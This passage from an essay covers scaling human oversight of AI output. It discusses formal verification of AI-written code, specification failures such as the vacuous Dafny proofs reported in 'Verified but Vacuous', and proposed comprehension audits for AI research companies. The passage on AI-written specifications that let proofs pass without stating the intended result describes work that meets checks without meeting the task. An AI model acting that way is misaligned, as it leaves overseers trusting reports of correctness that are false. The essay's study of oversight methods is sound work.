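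### Reading specifications instead of code

Formal verification could spare people from reading the code. It starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. A person or an AI system then writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if the AI system writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the system has to try again.

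Until recently, formally verifying software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input up to 64 MB would crash the program. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

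The proofs came to about 180 million lines. Reading them at one line a second would take 50,000 hours, but with the proof checker, people need to read only the specification and the assumptions behind it.

This saves more time when more items can share a specification. Not crashing is a goal that fits almost any program, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project proved that 239 test programs meet it. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating work from one proof language into another. People defined once how to generate a specification for each translation task, and the number of verified tasks could then grow without more human oversight. For such work, the review elasticity would be close to 0.

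People can avoid even more reading when they check mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. The theorem itself fits in one sentence, so a mathematician can quickly confirm that Claude proved the right statement, though they must also check the definitions it uses.

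Most pull requests have their own purpose, so someone has to read a new specification for each one. If reading it takes six minutes instead of 24, a team can handle four times as many changes in the same hours, but beyond that its review time will still grow with output.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

A proof establishes only what its specification states. Anthropic and Theorem's specifications rule out crashes, memory errors and the failure of checks built into the programs. A customer-balance program that ignores refunds, like the one in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, could still meet these requirements. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work but rarely fails in a way that automatic tools detect. According to OpenNET, the proofs also don't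 cover problems with parallel threads, code that a program loads while it runs, or faulty hardware.

When AI writes the specification as well as the proof, the specification may not say what the program should do. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification. The prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues had copied from earlier research, included an example that also lacked such a statement. The result is therefore better evidence of how little an acceptance rate shows than of Claude's ability.

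In a second system, which Vempaty and colleagues designed themselves, every accepted program had to refer to its specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of these programs still failed hidden tests. A specification can be too weak even if the program refers to it. For example, if the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still satisfy the specification.

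Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, give an example of a specification that hides an error. Researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system translated it into a formal statement in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a computer could "prove" the false step.

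They also warn that the proof may be about a model of the program instead of the program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how one widely used system keeps its copies of data in agreement, it essentially reproduced the textbook method. The description passed every check but had little to do with the software. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this problem by working directly on compiled code, although they still had to model the processor and operating system.

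Reading a specification can therefore require as much care as reading code, and a mistake in a specification may matter more, because an omission in one that covers 10,000 changes affects all of them. A team could spend the hours it saves reading shared specifications closely, and sample the rest. If 11% to 15% of proved programs were wrong, as in Vempaty and colleagues' second system, a random 300 would include about 34 to 44 of them, so even reviewers who missed most of the faults would notice a problem.

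### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different use of sampling for companies that automate AI research. Their comprehension audits test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. The auditors sample "contributions", such as a completed experiment or a change in how the company trains its models. One contribution may include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs.

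The auditors are experts, preferably from outside the company, who spend months there with access to its code and plans. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as little human review. They study the work before telling the people responsible that it was chosen, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram.

The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles an oral exam. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display things but not to answer questions. At least one person must understand each important aspect well enough, and the auditors look for evidence that someone already did when the team approved the work. Nobody has to explain why an AI model behaves as it does internally, since the whole field has trouble with that.

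A contribution can pass, pass on condition that the team fixes certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company must stop releasing or internally using anything that depends on the contribution until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The company may not punish individuals for a failed audit, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

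The number of audits needed follows from the same formula as before:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers are correct only if auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised 80% and the failure rate was 10%, the chance of finding at least one failure in 22 audits would fall from 90% to 84%. If all 22 contributions passed, up to about 13% of the company's work could still be work that nobody there properly understands.

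Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. This excludes the time to train the auditors and set up their access. Each audit would take about 52 hours, far more than a code review, but the number of audits can stay the same as output grows. The hours per audit may still rise if AI makes each contribution larger, because the auditors will have more to study.

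The estimate also leaves out the largest demand on staff time, which is understanding their work in the first place. An audit doesn't reduce that time. If AI agents produce more than people can follow, the company must either have staff spend longer on the work or accept failures and halts. A strict audit would therefore slow output to the rate at which people can understand it, instead of letting scrutiny per item keep falling.

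Nobody has tried comprehension audits yet. They may improve understanding even among people the auditors never meet, because people in a 1996 experiment cited by Bodkin and colleagues checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision. But the grading rules are untested, and two auditors might disagree about what counts as adequate understanding. In the proposed pilot, auditors would grade separately to measure how often they agree, with a target of 90%. If they found no gaps, that could mean that staff understood their work or that the audits missed the gaps. A team can plant errors in code to test whether its checks work, but planting gaps in understanding would be difficult because someone would have to pretend convincingly not to understand.

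People can also understand a piece of work and still be wrong about it. Under the proposed rules, an error of scientific judgement does not count as a failure, so the audits would have to be used alongside checks of the work itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, which the audits would require, but neither has committed to testing what its staff understand. An audit that can stop a release also puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals have none. Bodkin and colleagues expect competing companies to be tempted to weaken the audits, and think the strongest protection would be outside rules that bind every company.
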